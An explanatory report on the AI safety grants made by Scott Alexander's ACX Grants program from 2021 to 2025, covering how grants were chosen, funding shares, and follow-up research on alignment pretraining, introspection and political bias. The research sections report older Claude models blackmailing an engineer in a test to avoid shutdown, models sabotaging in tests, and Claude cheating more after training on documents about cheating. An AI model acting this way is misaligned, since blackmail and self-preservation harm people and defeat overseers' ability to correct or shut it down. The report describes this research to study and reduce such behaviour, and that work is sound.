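# AI Safety Projects Funded by ACX Grants, 2021 to 2025

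## How AI safety projects were chosen in each round

ACX Grants is Scott Alexander's program of small grants to charitable and scientific projects. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). He has announced winners three times, in December 2021, February 2024 and autumn 2025, and the grants with published amounts add up to about $4.6 million. Most of the money went to medicine, global development, animal welfare and science. About a tenth went to AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. This work includes technical research, policy and training people for either. Individual grants have ranged from $1,000 to $150,000.

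An applicant fills in a short form. Volunteers who know the field read the more promising applications, Alexander makes the final choice, and a partner charity usually sends the money, which comes from him and other donors. ACX Grants has often handled AI safety applications differently. In 2021 another fund took them over, in 2024 Alexander tried to stay away from the technical ones, and he did not name a panel to read them until 2025.

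### 2021: the referral to the Long-Term Future Fund

Alexander opened the first round with $250,000 of his own money and a broad list of welcome causes that included preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. His reasoning came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find which ways of giving do the most good. He argued that governments and billionaires already fund the obvious opportunities, so someone with less money might do best as a kind of angel investor in projects too small or too odd for them to notice.

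Alexander received 656 applications. He reported in *ACX Grants Results* that outside donors, including the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, added $1.3 million. He found volunteer readers for biology, animal welfare, forecasting, science policy, global health and politics, but made the final decisions himself. He didn't need readers for AI because the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within Effective Altruism Funds, had offered to judge every application that touched on AI or on the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Alexander passed these applications to Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal of the LTFF and did not consider them further.

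Alexander explained in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* that he had a month or two to compare proposals as different as antibiotic simulations and a book on gender norms. Properly estimating the value of even one would have taken longer, so he relied on specialists. He had some evidence that this helped, since his five biology readers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. The readers evidently saw something he did not, though people with similar training can also make the same mistakes. On three proposals, one reader gave the highest possible score and another gave the lowest.

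He also considered whether other funders would pay for AI projects if he did not. In 2021 several rich funders were competing to support work on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He reasoned that anyone who brought him a good alignment project had probably been turned down by funders who knew more than he did, had never heard of those funders, or was keeping him as a backup. If a poverty project and an AI project looked equally valuable, he thought he would do more good by funding the poverty project and leaving the AI one to the LTFF. The LTFF then told him it would fund every good AI proposal he received, and another donor offered to take the ones it declined.

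The argument holds only if those funders picked up the good applications, and that is hard to trace. The LTFF had not made its decisions when Alexander announced his winners, and he promised to relay them. His later progress reports cover the 38 grants on his own list and two made by outside donors, and credit none to the LTFF. The fund was giving freely at the time. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* lists 34 grantees for the second half of 2021. For the next sixteen months, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million and an acceptance rate of 37 percent, including applications rejected at first glance. Alexander accepted about 6 percent of his, so an AI applicant may well have been better off with the referral. Even a complete search of the LTFF's reports could miss some referred projects, though, because 52 of its grantees in those sixteen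 months asked it not to report on their grants publicly.

The two grants from outside donors came through ACX Grants +, through which Alexander showed applications to wealthy people and foundations who could fund them directly. One went to Luca De Leo, an Argentine who wanted to get into AI safety research. About 500 applicants agreed to have their applications published on the blog for any reader to support, an option called ACX Grants ++.

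### 2024: a rule and its exceptions

Alexander announced the second round with $250,000 of his own and $70,000 in pledges, and expected to make 10 to 15 grants. This time he had no arrangement with the LTFF to take the AI applications. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he warned applicants that he was hesitant to fund AI safety or EA community-building himself, because he found such work hard to judge and might have conflicts of interest. Those proposals were more likely to end up on an experimental "impact market" he was setting up for projects he turned down.

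More donors came forward, and Alexander made 33 grants from 351 proposals, though he later gave the number as 34. He named the people who read proposals on biology, global health and animal welfare, but named no one for AI, though he also sent short lists of proposals to a few dozen people he did not name. He said he had turned down several alignment proposals because he could not fully evaluate them, and he pointed those applicants to an OpenAI grant program that was about to close.

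He still made four AI safety grants. Two went to groups that support alignment researchers, the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop and Apart Research. His evaluators liked the workshop, and its organizers planned to pass the money on to promising participants, so, he wrote, "I don't have to figure out which ones those are myself." When he funded Apart Research, he promised to return to his rule afterward. The other two grants went to a journalism fellowship and an Australian policy group continuing work from his first round. None of the four required him to judge a particular piece of alignment research. His rule seems to have kept out individual researchers with technical proposals, whose work he felt least able to assess.

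### The impact market

Alexander offered the applicants he turned down a second chance at funding through an impact market. In an impact market, investors fund a project at the start and receive shares in it, called impact certificates. If the project goes well, a charitable funder may buy the certificates later, and the investors keep any profit. Impact markets are meant to let people who disagree with a grantmaker bet on their own judgment.

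Alexander's rule set the price of a successful project's certificate at the amount a funder would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success the funder would have assigned. If the LTFF would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thought had a 50 percent chance of success, it would pay $40,000 for the certificate after a success. An investor who put in $20,000 and shared the LTFF's estimate would expect only to break even, while one who correctly put the chance at 80 percent would expect to get back $32,000.

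A trial impact market in 2023 had gone reasonably well. Alexander's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* describes 18 forecasting projects and five judges who set their final value, and Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* puts the total payout at $31,000. Manifund, the charity that has handled payments for ACX Grants since the 2024 round, also ran the larger market that followed. According to Alexander, about 140 rejected applicants qualified and expressed interest, but only 44 had finished the paperwork when the market opened in March 2024. Five possible buyers had signed up: the LTFF, two other funds within Effective Altruism Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the next round of ACX Grants. To avoid coming under securities law, Manifund paid investors only in credit that they could give to other charities. Alexander said he would not buy any certificate that he valued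 at less than half its starting price.

A few of the projects concerned AI safety. Manifund staff recommended an online Turing test, a game in which players try to tell a language model from a person, partly because they expected research on AI deception to become more important. The game's creator, camrobjones, asked for $5,000 in *Run a public online Turing Test* and raised $1,999. The staff also liked a plan for YouTube episodes on AI risk and two other subjects. Users of the prediction site Manifold kept a list of projects that had not yet reached their minimum funding. *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* records that, of these, the YouTube project and a local group called AI Safety Tokyo reached the minimum, and a study of the economic disruption AGI might cause did not.

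In the comments on Manifund's announcement of the market, readers argued about who would gain from it. One pointed out that if a project costs $1 and a funder later pays the $10 it is worth, the investor takes the whole surplus and the funder might as well have paid the $1 itself. The pricing rule partly answers this by tying the later payment to the size of an ordinary grant. Another reader noted that ACX Grants had already had first pick of the proposals. The critic then raised a harder case, a project the funder would have refused in advance because it looked too unlikely to work. The rule bases the payment on the grant the funder would have made, and in this case there would have been no grant. The reply was that each funder would decide for itself. Every project on this market was one Alexander had declined to fund, so the harder case was common for him as a buyer.

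Manifund had planned to send the funders progress reports at the end of 2024 and ask them for valuations. In the summer of 2025, Alexander joked that he had forgotten about the market until Austin Chen of Manifund reminded him, and he invited the projects to apply for final funding. He had still not dealt with the certificates when he announced that year's winners in the autumn. Manifund had lost enthusiasm much earlier. In a review of its work in early 2024, it reported that investors were hard to interest and that it had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. A 2026 retrospective, *What happened to impact markets*, acknowledges that small-scale tests "didn't pan out", because people with an investor's judgment are scarce and the overhead is too high for small sums. It mentions no payout from the 2024 market. The AI projects that Alexander had steered to the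 market raised modest sums there at best.

### 2025: a panel for AI

For the third round, Alexander put in $200,000 and hoped others would add $800,000. Because some earlier grantees had grown into valuable companies, he also warned that startups might have to give ACX Grants a claim on future equity. He received 654 applications and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Alexander, 2025) lists 39 of these with amounts. Alexander kept a few others secret at the grantees' request.

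Alexander's credits now included three AI evaluators: Sydney von Arx, Jake Mendel and Habryka, who had taken the AI applications for the LTFF in 2021. The outside consultants included the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Alex Turner. For the first time, Alexander made direct grants for technical work. Three of the five AI safety grants, totaling $70,000, paid for research on how language models behave. The other two, totaling $95,000, paid for policy work. The new reviewers are the most likely reason for the change, though Alexander did not explain it.

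Conflicts of interest remained a concern even with expert readers. Alexander belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and two of the five grants were close to its work. Aaron Silverbook's project pursued an idea that Alexander had suggested as a joke in a post for the group, and Bengusu Ozcan's team writes similar scenarios for European policymakers. Alexander mentioned both connections when he announced the grants. Twice that year, a grantee was one of his own evaluators, and each time he brought in an outside funder to share the cost.

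Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027, and in spring 2026 he gave a provisional date of "next winter" (Alexander, *Open Thread 428*). In the meantime, he agreed to evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn that has recently focused on AI. Two years earlier, he had hoped to leave most such evaluations to others.

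### The grants and their share of the money

The table counts a grant as AI safety if its purpose, as Alexander described it when he made the grant or in a later progress report, was to improve how AI systems behave, to influence AI policy, or to bring people into the field and support them. It leaves out grants made for other work, even if the recipient later moved into AI safety.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
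|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anonymous doctoral student | $5,000 | Interviewing for computer science professorships |
| 2021 | Nathan Ashby | $90,000 | A year of political work in Australia |
| 2021 (ACX Grants +) | Luca De Leo | Not published | Starting out in AI safety research |
| 2024 | Tarbell Fellowship | $32,000 | Early-career journalism, mainly on AI |
| 2024 | Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors | $65,000 | Policy advocacy in Australia |
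| 2024 | Conceptual Boundaries Workshop | $40,000 | Further research by participants |
| 2024 | Apart Research | $59,000 | Supporting new alignment researchers |
| 2025 | Aaron Silverbook | $5,000 | Thousands of AI-written novels in which AI behaves well |
| 2025 | David Rozado | $50,000 | Measuring and reducing bias in language models |
| 2025 | Adam Morris | $15,000 | Training models to report how they reach decisions |
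| 2025 | Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors | $65,000 | Policy advocacy in Australia |
| 2025 | Bengusu Ozcan | $30,000 | Explaining AGI to policymakers in the European Union |

AI safety projects received $95,000 of the $1,648,500 in published grants in 2021, or 6 percent. They received $196,000 of $1,309,000 in 2024, or 15 percent, and $165,000 of $1,645,000 in 2025, or 10 percent. The share was highest in 2024, the round in which Alexander most wanted to avoid AI safety. With so few grants, one decision can change these shares a lot. Almost all of the 2021 money went to Ashby, whose grant Alexander first described as a way to promote effective altruism in politics, with no mention of AI. Without that grant, the 2021 share would be 0.3 percent. Ashby and Sadler together received $220,000 of the $456,000 in published AI safety grants across all three rounds, so nearly half the money went to one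 line of policy work in Australia.

Three grants from 2025 are borderline cases, and the table excludes them. Nuño Sempere received $50,000 for Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for disasters of every kind. Simon Chen received $25,000 to improve the forecasts that language models make. Alejandro Acelas received $24,000 for an AI tool that defends against bioweapons by checking whether people who order synthetic DNA have a legitimate use for it. Counting all three would raise the 2025 share to 16 percent, slightly above the 2024 share.

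### How Alexander follows up

Alexander asks grantees how their projects went and publishes or summarizes the answers. He first did this in 2022, when grantees also scored their own progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Alexander offered three possible explanations: applicants had been too pessimistic when they applied, they were now exaggerating to look good, or things really had gone better than expected. In support of the third, he cited a sudden flow of money into effective altruism from the FTX Future Fund, which gave several of his grantees much larger sums. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The anonymous student and De Leo each gave themselves an 8, and Ashby's entry had no score.

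The second exercise, in 2025, covered both earlier rounds and published no scores. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander went through 73 projects and marked 17 as having sent no update or response, partly because his request had landed in spam folders. The 17 included three of the seven AI safety grants made by then, those to De Leo, Tarbell and Apart Research. In such cases he looked for a website or other public traces and wrote the entry himself. An entry in these posts may therefore be a grantee's own account, Alexander's reading of a web page, or a mixture of the two.

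Neither exercise covered the applicants Alexander had turned down. A reader who commented on his 2025 post suggested asking them how far they had got without the money, which would show how many good projects he had missed. It would also help show how much of the winners' success would have happened without the grants, which their progress reports cannot establish. Another commenter objected to his conclusion that people with recognizable credentials had done better than scrappy newcomers. If he was worse at judging newcomers than people with credentials, he would have picked more bad ones, and the newcomers he funded would do worse as a group even if newcomers in general were just as capable.

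## Research on how language models behave

Aaron Silverbook, Adam Morris and David Rozado received the three 2025 grants for research on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A fourth grantee, the statistician Michael Sklar, received $100,000 in 2021 for drug-trial software and later moved into AI safety. Silverbook's $5,000 grant was the smallest of the four, but researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have since worked on the question that motivated it.

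### Novels in which AI behaves well

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing them. A lot of the pretraining text describes AI that lies to people or turns on them. Some researchers worry that a model that has learned from this text will act the same way once it is told that it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

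Critics of *AI 2027* raised a version of this worry, saying that people who describe an AI disaster may help cause it. The report's publisher, the AI Futures Project, replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing mainly that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Anthropic's model Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and very little like a robot from a film. The post also discussed an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents about Claude cheating at its tasks. Claude cheated more often afterward, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. The group added that if the worry were justified, a million stories about well-behaved AI should make models safer.

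Alexander made this last suggestion as a joke, and Silverbook offered to carry it out. He and a cofounder were already setting up a publishing house for AI-written fiction. In his proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that a training set of a trillion words might contain a billion words of fiction about AI, with the AI misbehaving in about 70 percent of it. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he estimated that about $7,000 would double the amount of fiction in which AI behaves well. Alexander paid for computing time "on the off chance that this helps." It is doubtful that the grant made a difference, because Silverbook had written that he would probably pay for the project himself if nobody else did.

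The first 500 novels were poor. Silverbook complained in *Hyperstition Progress Report* of dropped plot threads, confused names and stock phrases that appeared a dozen times in a book. The models were especially bad at planning a long story, so he gave them existing plots to rewrite. According to *Silicon Morality Plays*, about 2,000 outlines came from chatbot summaries of popular public-domain fiction, and another 3,000 came from a collection called WikiPlots. ACX readers sent about 200 suggestions, though most lacked enough detail for a model to follow. In one finished book, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that does not turn evil.

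Silverbook released the novels for anyone to download. Developers choose their own training data, however, so releasing the novels does not ensure that any model is trained on them. When Alexander announced the grant, he said that work on this problem was continuing. Silverbook later wrote that people at AI labs were experimenting with the books, but did not name the labs or give results.

He then produced a second collection to test an idea from the researcher Alex Turner. A developer could invent a new kind of being with no reputation, train a model on stories about its goodness, and tell the model that it is such a being, instead of trying to outweigh all the existing stories about bad AI. Silverbook's *Special Persona Training* describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, about angelic beings who never stop helping people.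 Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Silverbook called the $5,000 "a useful drop in the bucket" toward the cost of generating about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, tested both collections in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026). The group added each one to a model's midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. It used 5,219 texts (about 881 million tokens) from the first collection and 28,872 stories (about 346 million tokens) from the second. It then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Models trained on either collection did much worse than a model trained on documents Geodesic had generated for the purpose.

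The angel stories showed some promise. When told in the prompt that it was one of the beings, a model trained on the stories chose the misaligned action less often than a model trained on ordinary data. This is weak evidence for the stories because Geodesic had also removed most writing about AI from the story-trained models' data. In the main experiment, that step alone reduced misaligned answers.

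The researchers suspect that novels are an inefficient way to describe how an AI should behave, because so much of their text describes scenery, plot and other characters. In the comments on the LessWrong post announcing *Alignment Pretraining*, one of them estimated that the angel stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of good behavior as Geodesic's own documents. Silverbook also wrote that he had become more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character, and suggested trying something closer to CocoMelon, a simple and repetitive cartoon for very young children.

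### Evidence from other texts

Geodesic's main experiment tested the broader hypothesis without using Silverbook's stories. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus AI-generated articles, lectures, story passages and other documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

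Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions. They had based the added documents on the scenarios in 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 came from an AI safety textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
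| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model. However, adding such documents only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase. The benefit of the good examples survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on them gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

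This counts against the AI Futures Project's expectation that post-training would erase what a model had learned earlier. But a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that much of the gain came from the similarity between the added documents and the test questions. The results on the textbook questions are partial evidence against this, since those questions had no matching documents and the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent. However, they use the same two-choice format as the other questions and cover the same kinds of danger. Geodesic also trained each model only once, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

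A team at OpenAI then tested Geodesic's documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The team trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. As expected, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI did best on Geodesic's questions and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, but the gaps were smaller.

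The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The team suggested that documents about AI alignment might make the subject more prominent to a model however the stories end. At least for this set of documents, the results fit the AI Futures Project's argument that training on hard problems will increasingly outweigh pretraining.

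Anthropic got better results with fiction. Some of its older models would blackmail an engineer in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training had mostly covered chat, so in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned about AI in pretraining. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers generated stories about AI that follows Claude's constitution, none of which involved blackmail.

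Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to their other documents, which cut blackmail and other bad behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They used larger models and far less fiction than Silverbook, and they wrote the fiction for a narrower purpose, so it is unclear from the two sets of results which difference mattered. Their stories describe the AI's reasons for its choices and show it staying calm in hard conversations. They were unsure whether these features were necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would be enough.

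They also found a more efficient method than stories. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas brought misbehavior close to zero. The success of good stories does not prove that bad ones caused the blackmail, since training on good examples might improve a model's behavior whatever caused the misbehavior. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that models become better aligned, without losing ability, when their developers introduce an assistant with chosen values during pretraining.

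### Whether a model can explain its decisions

When a person asks a language model why it recommended one apartment over another, its answer will be sensible but may have little to do with how it made the choice, because the model has seen many examples of people explaining such choices and can imitate them. Adam Morris wants to train models to give true answers, which requires some way of knowing what the true answer is.

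One solution is to give the model a preference and then ask about it. Suppose researchers decide that an apartment's score should be 5 × light + 2 × quiet − 1 × distance from work. They describe many pairs of apartments, work out which apartment in each pair scores higher, and fine-tune a model to choose it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples don't mention the weights 5, 2 and −1, only the choices. The researchers can then ask the model how much each feature matters to it and compare its answer with the weights. They can also test the model on new pairs to check that it learned to use the weights.

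Morris had tried this approach before he received the grant. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) reported in *Self-Interpretability* that models could accurately describe the weights they had learned in fine-tuning. Further training in explaining their decisions made the descriptions more accurate. The improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including some that the researchers had not taught the models to make. Without this carryover, the training would be of little practical use, since people mostly want explanations of decisions whose causes they do not know.

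These results helped Morris's application. Alexander described them as "glimmers of surprisingly good introspective ability" and noted the evidence that training improves it. The grant was for a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing how well models explain themselves, and for experiments in training models to do well on it. Alexander hoped this would supplement interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It might also make chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a better guide to how it reached the answer. He thought it could even help with questions about AI consciousness.

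Whether this ability counts as introspection depends on how the model produces its reports. Fine-tuning on thousands of choices that favor bright apartments might separately teach a model to choose bright apartments and to say that light matters to it. Its report would then be true even if the model never examined its own decision process. The model might also imagine a few choices and infer its preferences from them, as an outside observer would. For many safety purposes, an accurate report is useful either way. The distinction matters more for claims about consciousness and for judging whether the reports will stay accurate when the model's behavior changes. A model that can describe its reasons accurately might still lie about them when it has something to gain.

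### Political bias

Alexander funded David Rozado, a professor who studies political bias in language models, to build tools that measure this bias and to find out which prompts or kinds of fine-tuning reduce it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on unusually accurate forecasters, was to help. People already ask chatbots to summarize research on disputed subjects such as the minimum wage, and later models may do such research themselves. Alexander asked how anyone could be sure that these models were free of the political biases that affect people.

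One of Rozado's approaches tests for bias by checking whether a model's judgments are consistent. This is useful on the many political questions where experts disagree about the truth, which makes it hard to check a model's conclusions directly. A researcher writes two descriptions of a study on the minimum wage, with the same data, sample and statistical method. In one version, the study finds that a higher minimum wage reduced employment, and in the other that it did not. The model rates the quality of the method in each version separately. If it gives the first a 5 and the second an 8, the difference must come from something other than the method.

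A single pair of studies shows little, since a model's ratings can vary for trivial reasons. Over many pairs on different subjects, these random differences should roughly cancel out. If the model still consistently rates studies with left-wing findings higher than otherwise identical studies with right-wing findings, or the reverse, it has a political bias in how it judges evidence.

A perfectly rational reader might not always pass the test. If a hundred good studies agree and a new one contradicts them all, the reader has reason to suspect a hidden flaw in the new one, even if its method looks sound. A model that rates the new study lower for this reason is using the earlier evidence, but the test would count this as bias. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing subjects where the evidence is fairly balanced, or by asking only about the method as described. A model could also pass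 by rating every study the same, regardless of quality. A model that rates each study fairly might still leave out studies that favor one side when it writes a summary.

A developer trying to remove the bias could fine-tune a model on pairs like these until its ratings matched, without changing how it answers ordinary political questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to their blackmail test improved its score on the test but did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Rozado's interventions will therefore need checking on tasks that look quite different from the training tasks.

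### From drug trials to AI safety

In 2021, Michael Sklar, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics at Stanford, applied for a grant to help the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check new designs for clinical trials, a project unrelated to AI safety. Statisticians can design trials that are faster and more efficient than usual, for example by changing the plan as results come in. But the FDA has to know how often such a trial would lead it to approve a drug that does not work, and estimating this for a complicated design can take an enormous number of computer simulations. Alexander hoped that software for the FDA's statisticians would speed up their reviews and make companies more willing to propose better designs. Sklar had given talks at the agency, which seemed interested.

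The project went well at first. After a year, Sklar's company, Confirm Solutions, had received more money from FTX and had two or three people working full-time, and he rated his progress 10 out of 10. Alexander reported that the team claimed to have made simulations of some standard designs about a million times faster. By 2025 Sklar put the gain in efficiency at about ten million times. The team had also written a paper, released its software for anyone to use, and shown the paper and software to the FDA and its European counterpart. Sklar said the regulators encouraged the team to start by using the method for supplementary analysis in companies' submissions.

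OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the account Alexander published, Sklar wrote that the model "shook up our AI timelines", meaning the team's expectations of how soon very capable AI would arrive. The team renamed itself Confirm Labs and switched to AI safety, working on interpretability and on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Sklar and a colleague later researched transformer circuits at Anthropic. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and a circuit is a group of its parts that together perform a step of a task. By 2025 Sklar had left to do what he called open research.

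Alexander wrote that he almost always approves when a grantee moves to AI safety, but that he still wondered what might have become of the original project. Sklar replied that AI would probably be able to write this kind of trial software by 2030 anyway. He thought the new mathematics was harder to replace, and that part was finished. He did not address the years before 2030, when patients might have benefited from faster trials, or the slow work of persuading regulators and drug companies to rely on a new method, which better software will not do automatically. The team gave up that work just after the regulators had shown some interest.

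The grant contributed indirectly to the later AI safety work. It supported Sklar while he was still looking for a programmer, and may have helped him attract later funding and people. But by 2022 FTX was also funding the team, and the team changed its plans because of GPT-4.

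## Training, journalism and individual careers

Sklar moved into AI safety on his own. Alexander also made several grants for field-building, or bringing people into a field and supporting them there. Some went to organizations that find and train newcomers. Others each paid one person's expenses when a few thousand dollars might affect what that person did next.

It is hard to tell how much these grants achieve, because people who apply for a fellowship or a career grant already want to enter the field, and the most capable of them are the most likely to get in without help.

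### Apart Research

Esben Kran received $59,000 in 2024 for Apart Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. Apart runs weekend research events, called sprints or hackathons, and gives the most promising participants longer-term support. Anyone can join online, so a physicist or a software engineer can try the work without moving or leaving a job.

A sprint team has about 48 hours to investigate a question and write a report. People with good reports can enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning the idea into a research proposal. The best proposals lead to the Fellowship, where participants work on a paper for four to six months with help from mentors and a project manager. Apart Research said in November 2025 that it deliberately advances only a few of the many people it admits, so that it can spend most on those who do well. Its best-known paper, DarkBench,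 tests chatbots for manipulative design tricks. In 2025 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, included it in the small share of papers presented as talks.

Selecting people by their results depends on good judging. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes assessing eight entries to a sprint that September. The organizers had estimated 20 to 30 minutes for each report, including written feedback. Schipper read seven in one evening, and a script that checked his scores showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level.

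Apart has published figures on its work several times. The first column comes from a funding proposal written around the time of Alexander's grant.

| | Early 2024 | Spring 2025 | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 19 | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 1,248 | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Projects submitted | 209 | Not given | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Fellows | 24 | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
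| Papers | 6 | 22, peer-reviewed | 22, peer-reviewed | 60+ "publications" |
| Jobs found | 2 expected | 26 | 30 | Not given |

The jump in submitted projects is plausible, though it looks odd. The September 2026 sprint alone drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, and five or six events of that size would account for the increase. The figures for papers are harder to compare because the latest one no longer specifies peer review. The count of 22 was also probably out of date by November 2025, since Apart had reported a new paper at NeurIPS, another leading conference, without raising the total.

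The 30 jobs are the best measure of whether Apart brings people into the field. That is a small number compared with 5,000 participants, though Apart admits it has kept poor track of people who attended at local sites. Apart names Cameron Tice among its successes. He founded Geodesic Research, the group that tested Silverbook's novels, and said his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. Another former fellow, Luke Marks, estimated the program had saved him one and a half to two years on the way to a research fellowship at Anthropic. Apart chose these examples, and it picks fellows for their ability, so some fellows would have found such work anyway.

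Apart seems to reach people who are new to research. AI Safety México, which hosted local sites for a hackathon aimed at the Global South, reported that almost nobody in its group had done AI safety research before. One of the group's projects, on protecting a middle power's sovereignty over AI, went on to the Fellowship.

In its early 2024 proposal, Apart Research said it needed $164,000 to keep running for six months and wanted another $84,000 to grow. Alexander's $59,000 grant was worth about two months of basic costs. At the prices Apart quoted in late 2025, it would pay for about 12 fellows or four to five hackathons.

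Apart also had larger funders. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* reproduces a record of two grants, totaling $130,050, that the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended for Apart's early events. The LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both supported Apart in 2024. Alexander's money probably let Apart do somewhat more than it otherwise would have. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, later hired a participant in a March 2024 hackathon, held the month after Alexander announced the grant. Apart attributes the job largely to that event. The timing is consistent with the grant having contributed, but METR helped run the hackathon, and the event might well have gone ahead without Alexander's money.

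A year later, Apart Research nearly ran out of money. It publicly appealed for $954,800, enough to employ eight people for a year, and warned that its funds would last only until June 2025. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a donor who had given about $300 asked why an established group had no reserve. Apart replied that it had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned it down because the fund was short of money. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, and funders had been slow to respond.

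Apart says the LTFF rejected an application it had rated highly. If that is right, the LTFF could no longer fund every good AI proposal, which it had offered to do in 2021, and smaller donors had more reason to support AI safety than Alexander had assumed in his first round. He noticed that Apart seemed to need money urgently, but the grants he published that autumn do not include one to Apart.

Apart survived, at first with a smaller team. It had about four full-time staff in November 2025 and was still looking for donations. Apart Research's *About* page now lists eight, led by Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, and Kran has moved to the board. Apart also has a research division, which studies harmful manipulation by AI.

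The Fellowship may be changing more than the sprints are. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a 2026 profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a full-time, in-person program of six to eight weeks. That would suit fewer people with jobs and families than the remote version Alexander helped fund. The next sprint, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), is still online and is planned for December 11 to 13. Participants will look for ways to distinguish AI agents acting on their own from agents directed by people.

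### The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop

Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono received $40,000 in 2024 to support research by people attending a workshop on "boundaries." A boundary separates an agent from its surroundings and limits how each affects the other. For example, a cell's membrane lets some molecules in and keeps others out. Similarly, people learn about the world mainly through their senses and affect it mainly by speaking and moving.

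One way to make the idea precise is to divide the world into the agent's inside, its boundary and everything outside. With a perfect boundary, the outside can affect the inside only through the boundary:

P(inside next | inside now, boundary now, outside now) = P(inside next | inside now, boundary now)

Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given." Once someone knows the present state of the inside and the boundary, learning about the outside does not help them predict the inside any better. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. Real boundaries leak, so a researcher would measure how far the two sides of the equation differ.

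The idea could help with AI safety because nobody has a complete description of what people value, and a rule against forcing a way through someone's boundary requires much less. An AI following the rule could send a person a message but could not tamper with the person's brain. A similar rule might protect a computer system or a company. The AI might avoid some of the worst harms, though it would not necessarily be useful.

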